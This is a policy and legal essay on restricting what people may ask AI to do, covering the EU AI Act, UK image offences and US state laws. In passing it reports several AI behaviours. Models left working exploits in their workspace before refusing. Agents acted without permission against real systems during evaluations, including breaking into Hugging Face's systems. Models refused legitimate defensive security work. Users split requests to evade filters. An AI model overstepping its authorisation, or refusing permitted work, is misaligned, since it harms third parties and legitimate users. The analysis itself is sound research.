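# Legal limits on what people, firms and governments may ask AI to do

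## What exactly would be restricted, and at what point?

A task restriction is a legal rule about what someone may direct an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do. It differs from a rule about how a company builds the system, such as a duty to test it before release. A task restriction might apply to a student, a bank, an army, or the company that made the AI. Laws against fraud and hacking already apply to people who commit those crimes with an AI's help. Some lawmakers want further limits because the most capable systems are general-purpose, meaning that one product will attempt nearly any task a person can describe.

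*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal idea of general-purpose AI to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act's definition covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the maker puts them on the market.

An older kind of AI product does one job, such as scoring loan applicants. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why such products suited regulators. The maker of loan-scoring software trains it on records of past loans. An evaluator can hold back some of those records, run the software on them and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. This tests the software's only job. The maker and the lender both know what the product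 is for, and can foresee most of the ways it might hurt someone. A regulator who approves the product has more or less approved its use.

That link does not hold for a general-purpose model. The same model may write a children's story, draft a contract and debug a payment system, and each job raises different worries: unsuitable material in the story, invented facts or leaked client secrets in the contract, and security holes in the code. An evaluator learns rather little about any of these from testing the bare model, since its behaviour changes with the instructions and extra training that other firms add later. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators who target the model anyway have little to go by except its size and the amount of computing used to train it. These are easy to measure but are poor guides to harm.

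### Following one instruction

When someone types "find security flaws in this program" into a coding assistant, that person is the user. The company that offers the assistant is the deployer. It adds standing instructions and sends the request to the developer, the firm that trained the model and often runs it on its own servers. The model writes an answer or, if the deployer has set it up as an agent, opens the files and starts running tests. The user receives the result and may then fix the program, sell the information or break into a system. One company often has several of these roles. A user who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, can do everything described here except train the model.

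Lawmakers can intervene at five places along this path: access to the model, the request, the response, the act that follows, and the harm.

Limits on access determine who may use a model, or which version of it they may use. OpenAI already runs such a scheme voluntarily. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that uses identity and trust to give defenders stronger security abilities. For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI offered standard safeguards by default and "more precise safeguards" to members doing verified defensive work in authorised environments. From June 2026, individual members with access to the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing. A statute could make such a scheme compulsory.

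A limit on the request and a limit on the response look much the same to a user who gets a refusal, but their effects can differ. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built on existing vulnerabilities. Each task had three phases: explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that turns it into an attack. Among the seven models whose developers keep the parameters private, 99.5 percent of refusals came from the providers' automatic filters or from a switch to another model, rather than from the model itself declining. With GPT-6 Astra the block almost always came immediately, while Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before its refusals. In twelve phases, shared between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the refusal came after the model had already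 left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. A provider under a legal duty to refuse could have pointed to a refusal in all twelve.

Further along the path, the law need not mention AI. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, is part of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). Most of its offences depend on whether a person accessed a computer without authorisation, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Some useful controls apply further still from the computer. Describing how someone might make a biological weapon, Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who has a pathogen's genome still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders and license researchers.

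Once harm has occurred, the victim may sue. The hacking statute allows suits against the intruder, within limits, but the same subsection rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Claims against developers under other laws face the problem of foreseeability. Courts do not generally hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone, and the developer of a general-purpose model can likewise say that it could not have foreseen the particular use. If the deployer has retrained the model, a court also cannot easily separate the developer's contribution from the deployer's, because retraining changes the model itself. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, because developers are few, they keep control of the core systems, and everybody downstream depends on them.

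### Capability, use and outcome

Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, regardless of how it is used. A use prohibition covers a particular application, regardless of what else the system can do. An outcome prohibition covers a harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

The limit on self-replication in New South Wales's framework for government AI is naturally read as a capability prohibition. To enforce such a prohibition, somebody has to test the system before release and know what counts as failing. But none of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found states a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Capability prohibitions also cause difficulty when the capability is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A ban on models that can find security flaws would take them away from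 the people who repair software.

Most existing prohibitions are use prohibitions. The AI Act, for example, bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer their political opinions. Software that can do this may have many lawful uses, which the ban does not restrict. Enforcement means policing conduct through inspections, complaints and records, and it can begin only when someone misuses the system.

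Pure outcome prohibitions are rarer. One clause of the American hacking statute comes close, though it still requires intentional entry. A person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation is guilty of a further offence if damage and loss result, even if he neither wanted nor expected the damage. This kind of prohibition relies on incident reports and on liability afterwards. Because it covers only cases in which something went wrong, it suits harms such as a broken server but has a serious defect when the harm is an epidemic.

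Wang and colleagues would generally regulate applications and consequences, but they make an exception for cases like the epidemic. They accept rules about the technology itself where rules about conduct would be impractical, where the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks. That seems right as far as it goes, though people would still disagree about which dangers qualify.

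### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawmakers must also choose how precisely to describe what they restrict. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) illustrates the choice with speeding. "The speed limit is 55 mph" is a rule, so drivers know in advance how a court will judge them. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and somebody has to work out afterwards what was reasonable. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow observed that rules take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to interpret.

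AI law includes both rules and standards. The AI Act uses a rule, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 also uses a rule, with a threshold of 10^26 for "frontier" models. An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a standard. It would have required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm".

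Rules can restrict harmless systems and miss harmful ones. A computing threshold, for example, can cover a harmless climate model but leave out a bot that spreads false news and uses little computing. People also find ways around rules. When the European Union regulated crops that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA, some seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to make altered crops that the rule didn't cover. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these crops may be no safer.

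A standard avoids much of this but has the drawback Kaplow described, which is awkward in a live AI service. If the law forbids "unreasonable" requests, an automated filter is the first to apply that term, and it must do so immediately, usually with no information beyond the conversation and the account.

### What the person had in mind

Many offences also require a mental state, which is what the person must have intended, known or disregarded for the act to be a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) set out the usual mental states, from most to least blameworthy, in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threats. A person acts with purpose when he consciously desires the result, and with knowledge when he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. He is reckless when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harming someone. He is negligent when he should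 have noticed the risk but did not.

An offender's state of mind can greatly change the maximum sentence for the same damage. Suppose an intruder's code wrecks a company's server and costs the company $5,000. For a first offence under the U.S. Code, he faces up to ten years in prison if he meant to cause the damage. If he broke in intentionally and caused the damage recklessly, the maximum is five years. If he broke in intentionally but caused the damage without intending it or being reckless, the maximum is one year.

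The user of an AI system knows why he is making a request. The developer knows statistically that some of its many users are criminals, but not that this particular user is one. A law that punishes only knowing assistance would therefore rarely apply to the developer, while a law that punishes negligent assistance might apply to it constantly. If a legislature leaves the required mental state vague, it also leaves largely unclear whom the law covers.

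### One request, four askers

The request "find security flaws in this program" could come from the program's owner, a tester the owner has hired, a thief, or an officer of an American intelligence agency. OpenAI uses nearly the same words as its example of an ambiguous request, because the answer could lead to a repair or a break-in. American federal law treats these four people quite differently, even if they send the same request.

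| Asker | Fact on which legality turns | Where evidence of it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Authority over the computers involved | Company records, licences |
| Hired tester | The client's permission, and its scope | The contract |
| Thief | No permission to enter the target computers | His plans and later conduct |
| Intelligence agency | Lawful authorisation for the operation | Government files, often secret |

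The request contains none of these facts. Even the words "my program" would not establish a right to enter the computers where it runs, because a company can own a program without having any right to enter its customers' computers. The agency depends on the statute's exemption for lawfully authorised intelligence activity, which covers only American agencies, so a foreign service that sent the same request would not be protected. If the thief is examining a copy on his own machine, he has not yet entered anyone else's computer, but his preparations may at some point amount to an attempt, which is also a crime under the statute.

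Some of the relevant facts do not yet exist when the request arrives. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a manner designed to avoid harm, and use what he learns primarily to make such devices or services, or their users, safer. The last condition depends on what the researcher does after the model has answered. If he finds a flaw and then uses it to extort money from the device's owner, he is not acting in good faith, even if he called himself a security researcher.

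Saebo and colleagues tested whether five models responded differently when users explained why they were asking. On a subset of 50 tasks, they added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a member of a security team, a tester working for a client, or someone benchmarking AI models. Three of the models barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful with safe requests, complying with 53.4 percent of them without an explanation and between 37.0 and 50.7 percent with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became less careful, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5 percent to between 20.8 and 50.6 percent. A model that believed these explanations would not be much of an improvement, because a thief could give them too.

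The researchers in this experiment rated a request's risk by how little work would remain to turn a correct answer into an attack, regardless of who was asking. By that measure, a model is correct to refuse to write an exploit for a properly hired tester. The measure is defensible for a model that cannot check credentials, but a court would ask whether the tester was authorized.

Refusing everyone also hinders people defending their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues recount that Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and its staff turned to open-weight models that they ran themselves. Hugging Face was asking about an attack on its own computers, but the models could not account for that when they refused.

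## What are people and firms already forbidden to ask of an AI?

Most of the laws that limit what people may ask of an AI do not mention AI. If a man tells a software agent to empty his neighbour's bank account and the agent succeeds, a court can convict him under existing law. But legislators and judges developed the rules on requesting and assisting crimes for cases in which one person asks or helps another. Some of those rules apply differently, or not at all, when the helper is a machine.

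### When the helper is a machine

Suppose a businesswoman asks an acquaintance to burn down a rival's warehouse. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, she commits the crime of solicitation when she asks, even if he refuses. If he sets the fire, she is also guilty of arson as his accomplice. Both rules require a second person, because solicitation means asking "another person" to commit a crime, and an accomplice is someone who helps or encourages a crime that somebody else commits.

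Suppose she gives the job to an AI agent that can control the warehouse's heating system. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so there is no offender for her to solicit or assist. But under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who deliberately brings about a crime through someone who bears no guilt for it is treated as having committed it herself, so she is still guilty of arson if the warehouse burns down. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held the mother guilty of murder.

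The American federal version of this doctrine, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, punishes anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it himself. It does not require the intermediary to be human, so it suits machines rather well. The Model Penal Code's version fits less neatly because it refers to causing an innocent or irresponsible "person" to act. The difference probably matters little, since a prosecutor could also ignore the doctrine and treat the AI agent as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar.

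A request is harder to prosecute if the AI refuses it. The businesswoman could be convicted of soliciting her acquaintance to commit arson even if the acquaintance refused. But if she asks an AI and it refuses, the solicitation charge fails because she has not asked another person, so the prosecutor has to argue that she attempted arson. American federal courts look for a "substantial step" towards the crime, and English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". A court might well treat an order that would have set the agent to work at once as an attempt, because it resembles lighting a fuse. Asking which heaters overheat most easily is only preparation.

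Innocent agency also depends on what the person intended. If a manager tells an agent to find a competitor's price list, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server to get it, the manager may not have intended a break-in. The American hacking statute would then be hard to use against him, because it generally requires intentional access. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts, cited by Schwab and colleagues, of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Nobody had asked for those acts, so a prosecutor could not rely on solicitation, aiding or innocent agency.

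### Does a prompt "create" or "request" an image?

Part 7 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes one kind of request an offence in its own right. It contains two offences for England and Wales concerning a "purported intimate image", which is an image that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but isn't, or isn't only, a photograph or film. The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers a fake made by hand in an image editor.

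To convict someone of creating such an image, prosecutors must prove that he created it intentionally, that the person shown did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she had. To convict someone of requesting one, they must prove that he made the request intentionally, that she did not consent to the request, and that he did not reasonably believe she had. The request offence applies whether or not anyone makes the image, and wherever the recipient of the request is. It also covers asking that an image, if one is made, include or leave out something in particular. Either offence carries up to six months in prison, a fine, or both. A defendant is not guilty if he proves he had a reasonable excuse, and the government must review how that defence works within two years.

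Both offences came into force on 6 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. In *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, the law firm Wiggin attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had produced edited sexualised images of people. Critics had already accused the government of acting too slowly.

A person who types a description into an image generator and gets a fake nude has very likely created it under the Act. He intended the image and caused it to exist. Using a photo editor would not excuse him, so it would be odd if using an image generator did. The law firm DLA Piper reads the Act this way in *Algorithm To Advantage*, and adds that a request is an offence even if no image results.

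Whether a prompt is also a "request" is much less clear, because the Act defines a request as one directed to a "person or persons", or made available to them. A chatbot is not a person, but a company is one in English law, so a prosecutor could argue that someone who uses a hosted service is making a request to the company that runs it. The Act helps this argument a little, since it counts complying with the conditions of an offer as a request, which fairly describes paying an app that advertises "undressing". A defendant would reply that nobody at the company received anything. The prosecutor's argument is easier to win if the defendant posted his prompt publicly under a woman's photograph, as many Grok users did, because other people could read it. If he ran an open-weight model on his own laptop, no other person or company received the prompt, and only the creation offence could apply.

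This matters most when a chatbot refuses a man's private prompt. No image exists, so he has created nothing. Prosecutors also cannot easily charge him with an attempt, because the general English law of attempt does not cover offences that only magistrates can try, and both offences are of that kind. He has therefore committed an offence only if his prompt was a request to the company. He would clearly be guilty if he had sent the same words to a freelance photo editor, even if the editor had turned him down.

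### Tools and publication

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a separate crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years, and a company's directors and managers are also liable if they consented to or connived at the offence. A person charged with possessing or supplying such a thing has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

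The words "made or adapted" cover an open-weight image model that someone has retrained on abuse material, because retraining adapts the model. A developer whose ordinary image model can be tricked into producing such material seems to fall outside the offence, since nobody made the model for that use.

The offence was not yet in force in August 2026, when the official text was last marked up and still labelled the image-generator sections "prospective". The Act became law on 29 April, but ministers brought only certain provisions into force on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification tools", according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* summary.

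Laws this strict make it difficult to test models, because the only way to find out whether a model will generate abuse images is to ask it for them. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the British government announced powers to designate developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers.

American federal law applies at a later stage than the British offences. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to, and it expressly covers "digital forgeries" made with AI. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence for publication is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48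 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A man who generates a fake nude of an adult colleague but shows nobody and threatens nobody commits a crime in England but does not violate the Act.

### The European Union's list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known list of prohibited uses of AI. The Act largely regulates products and their professional use. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses the system, except in a personal, non-professional activity, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. A landlord who scores his tenants with an AI may therefore be breaking the Act, while a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls under national criminal law instead.

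Each ban has conditions that narrow it.

| Banned practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques | They must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same tests of distortion and harm |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
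| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases | Only through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Exception for lawfully acquired data sets, including in law enforcement |
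| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Three permitted purposes, described below |
| Intimate images without consent (added 2026) | Only realistic images of identifiable people, with further limits on who is liable |
| Child sexual abuse material (added 2026) | Exception where national law gives a right to make it, as in a police investigation |

A company can break some of these rules unintentionally. The ban on manipulation covers systems that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so if a firm's AI sales agent learns a harmful deception, the firm's lack of intent is not a sufficient defence.

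The Act's bans have exceptions for police. Police may use live facial recognition in public to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. Separate, looser rules cover facial recognition on recorded footage. Police can also use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective facts. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

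The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind courts, but the law firm Paul, Weiss expects judges and regulators to find them persuasive (*European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*). Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case on its own facts.

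Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may use the same analysis on its customers. The Commission also reads the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A manager who pastes an employee's emails into a chatbot and asks whether she sounds resentful is therefore outside this particular ban, even though he wants the same information. The chatbot's developer would also learn little about whether a use is legal from reading such prompts. If a landlord asks for a ranking of people by their social media posts, for example, the legality of the ranking depends largely on what he does with it.

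The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 of the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. Developers pass the duty to comply on to their customers by contract. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* covers the eight original bans and tells customers not to use OpenAI's services for any of the banned practices, so a customer who uses them to breach Article 5 also breaches OpenAI's terms.

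### What the 2026 amendments added

The ban on sexual images made without consent is new. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which was mainly about simplifying the AI Act. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The final version is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

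Nearly any capable image model could produce such material if its developer removed the safeguards, so the regulation had to avoid banning all of them. Providers may still develop the technical capability, but they may not market a system intended to make the forbidden images. They also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. A provider of a general-purpose model can therefore break the law by marketing it without reasonable safeguards, even if the provider wanted no such images and its terms forbid them.

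The regulation's preamble lists measures that might count as reasonable, from cleaning the training data to filtering prompts and outputs. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also respond when users find ways around them. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases in this context. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block accounts, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

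Professional users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that generates a nude by accident has not broken the ban, even if its software should have had better filters. The ban on non-consensual intimate material does not cover cartoons, other unrealistic images, or edits that don't change how much of a body is exposed.

### Three American states

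Texas, Illinois and New York have taken different approaches, and none of the three laws is aimed at the ordinary person typing a request.

The prohibitions in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mostly depend on intent. The Act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent to discriminate. The Act bans systems for making child abuse images or illegal deepfakes only if producing or distributing such material was the "sole intent", so the ban is unlikely to cover any developer of a general-purpose model. Under the EU's amendment, such a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Texas Act also protects a company when somebody else misuses its system.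 Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and he must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. Government agencies face extra bans, including one on social scoring.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 forbids any person or company to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with safeguards, for other support, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. A person who tells a general chatbot about his depression does not violate the Act. The chatbot's developer may violate it if the developer is offering "therapy", but the Act's exemption for self-help materials makes it harder to tell what counts. *California Leads the Way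 With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a similar California bill that would forbid psychotherapy through companion chatbots. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a companion chatbot talks with anyone under 18. As Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, flatter the child, produce sexually explicit messages or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and binds the developer, not the child. A child may lawfully ask a chatbot to pretend to be her boyfriend, but the developer breaks the law if the chatbot agrees in a way the law prohibits. The attorney general can sue for damages, and a violation could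 also lead to the chatbot's closure and the destruction of data.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Flattery is one example. When a tutoring program tells a twelve-year-old she has written a wonderful essay, the same words could be meant to encourage her or to keep her online. California had tried a different method a month earlier, with a law that requires companion chatbot operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. The law also sets default limits on how long a child can chat, as Tobey and colleagues note.

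### Twenty jurisdictions compared

These examples come from places with unusually active legislatures. Schwab and colleagues looked for a more general pattern. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models, along with all defence and national security law. They broke 101 documents into individual provisions and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction.

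Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. Of the 127 prohibitions counted, 90 concerned a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (about five).

The wording varied as much as the legal force. Almost all of the EU's prohibitions used language such as "shall not". Japan and Taiwan mostly prescribed steps, and an organisation that takes them has complied even if the harm follows. Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates relied on "should". Of all the prohibitions, 56 percent did not specify who would notice a breach. The share that named no means of detection was higher among the absolute bans, at 27 out of 39.

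The researchers found only one prohibition dealing with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none dealing with offensive cyber capability. Either activity may still be illegal in those countries, because the study counted a law written in general terms only if it identified a harm specific to general-purpose AI and expressly extended to AI-generated material or conduct. An ordinary hacking statute would not qualify, even if it applied to someone who used an AI to hack.

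The totals need some caution for other reasons too. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the sample does not represent the world. They usually counted one provision for each section of a document, so a legislature that divides its text more finely appears to prohibit more. Their framework also draws heavily on the AI Act, so the EU's high score partly reflects how they defined their categories. These problems seem unlikely to reverse a ratio of nearly four to one, but they make the exact figure unreliable.

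### Would ordinary law be enough?

Some lawyers and politicians argue that legislators should not write laws specific to AI. A fraud victim loses the same money whether the fraudster writes his own emails or asks a chatbot to write them. A law that names a technology can become obsolete, and people can dispute whether a given program counts as AI. Such a law can also punish an act that is already a crime, so that the offender is punished twice. In the preamble to its 2026 amendments, the European Union therefore reminds member states not to breach the rule against double punishment when a forbidden image is also a crime under national law.

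That argument conflates two claims, that existing law is sufficient and that new law should not mention AI. Parliament evidently thought existing law insufficient, because it created the new British image offences, but it wrote them without naming AI. This looks like the best model available for dealing with people who use AI to harm someone deliberately, because it treats Photoshop and Grok users alike and should still apply when other software replaces those tools.

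The approach works less well where no person is guilty. A companion chatbot may encourage a child to keep secrets from her parents because of its training, without any employee wanting that. A law about people would then have no adult with bad intentions to apply to. New York had little choice but to regulate the product, which required the law to define it. The same is true of the EU's duty to install safeguards. Schwab and colleagues point out that the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce sexual images of children, and that people anywhere can then use the model. Prosecuting individual users would not change the developer's choice.

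It follows, I would say for most cases, that

 offences aimed at users can leave AI out, while duties aimed at suppliers usually have to name it.

The refused request fits neither description neatly. Parliament could close the British gap by slightly expanding the definition of a request to include one made to a machine. The argument for doing so is that a man who asks a chatbot for a fake nude of his colleague has the same intentions as one who asks a freelancer, and if one model refuses he can try another. The argument against is that solicitation is a crime partly because it may draw a second person into wrongdoing, which a request to a chatbot does not do. A refused prompt has also harmed nobody yet, and the police would learn of most cases only if developers reported their users' private conversations. Legislators might reasonably override these objections for child abuse images but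 not for lesser offences.

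## Why can forbidden tasks not simply be listed?

A legislature that finds existing law too weak could try to list every task that nobody may give to an AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a short list of this kind. AI companies have written much longer ones in their usage policies, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model. No legislature or company has produced a complete list, and better drafting would fix only some of the defects.

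### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

Two people with opposite aims may need the same task done. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges with three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, if vague or evasive answers count as refusals. They refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused 43.8 percent of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

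Removing the suspicious words from a filter would not help much. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole request scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The defenders' requests seem to have resembled attackers' requests in substance, as one would expect when both work on the same flaws.

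Explaining the context did not help students either. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or the students' defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. When the researchers removed those statements, the models refused only 13.7 percent of the same tasks. Newer models may react differently, and the 2026 tests described earlier found that giving a reason made one of them less helpful and another less careful.

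A law against asking an AI to analyse malware would stop defenders as well as attackers. Limiting the ban to requests made with criminal intent would exempt defenders, but the law would then forbid a purpose rather than a task, which creates other problems.

### Dividing a project into parts

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal policies that ban whole topics produce inconsistent decisions and hinder legitimate defenders. They add that such policies fail when someone disguises a request or splits it into parts.

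Divided requests cause the same difficulty outside cybersecurity. Most harmful projects consist of many smaller tasks, nearly all of which other people do for innocent reasons. A user can get around a list that names only the whole project by requesting the parts without mentioning the project, but listing the parts would forbid a great deal of ordinary work. Rewording the entries does not solve this, because the parts are harmful only in combination, and the user may be the only person who knows the plan for combining them.

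Splitting a project into separate requests is a bigger problem for a filter that checks each request against a list than for a court that applies a law to a person's conduct. After the event, the court can examine all the parts together, along with the defendant's messages and purchases, and infer what he was planning. A company can look back over a customer's earlier requests, but it cannot see the ones he sent to a competitor.

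Linder and colleagues would replace topic bans with a judgement on five points: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They would judge the technical content of the request rather than the user's stated intent, so users would gain nothing by lying about it. This is a sensible way to handle requests that could help both attackers and defenders. It probably helps less when a project is split into separate requests, since each could still look like a minor contribution.

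### Tasks that appear after the drafting

Regulators could write one set of rules for many older AI products. Wang and colleagues point out that software for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all helps someone make decisions about people, so it raises similar concerns about fairness and transparency. General-purpose models have no such shared function, so anyone listing forbidden tasks for them has to anticipate each harmful use separately.

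Drafters can easily miss a task that should be forbidden, as the Grok scandal shows. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, as they stood in November 2025. xAI's terms covered child safety, but xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all lacked a specific term on intimate images of adults made without consent. From 25 December, users generated at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children with Grok in about two weeks.

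xAI could still rely on broader terms about privacy and illegal activity. But a ban on illegal activity depends on what the law forbids at the time, and neither the British offence of creating fake intimate images of adults nor the EU's ban on them was yet in force. The EU's ban began to apply almost a year after the scandal, which was quick by the standards of European legislation.

A company can amend its list of forbidden tasks faster than a legislature can, but the list may still lag behind the company's own products. OpenAI stated in its service terms that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026, it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The terms and the product may be compatible, but a customer who read only the terms would misunderstand what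 OpenAI wanted people to do.

### No vehicles in the park

Even a list that anticipated every task would have to describe them in words, and words do not always have clear limits. The best-known example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", or people could not communicate with it, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds the core. New inventions keep adding such cases. Somebody then has to decide whether the word applies, because logic and dictionaries cannot settle the question.

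Adding a definition may make things worse. Hart imagined a judge who notices that a typical vehicle travels on land, carries a person and propels itself, and uses these three features as the test in every case. The judge would have to ban a child's electric car and admit bicycles.

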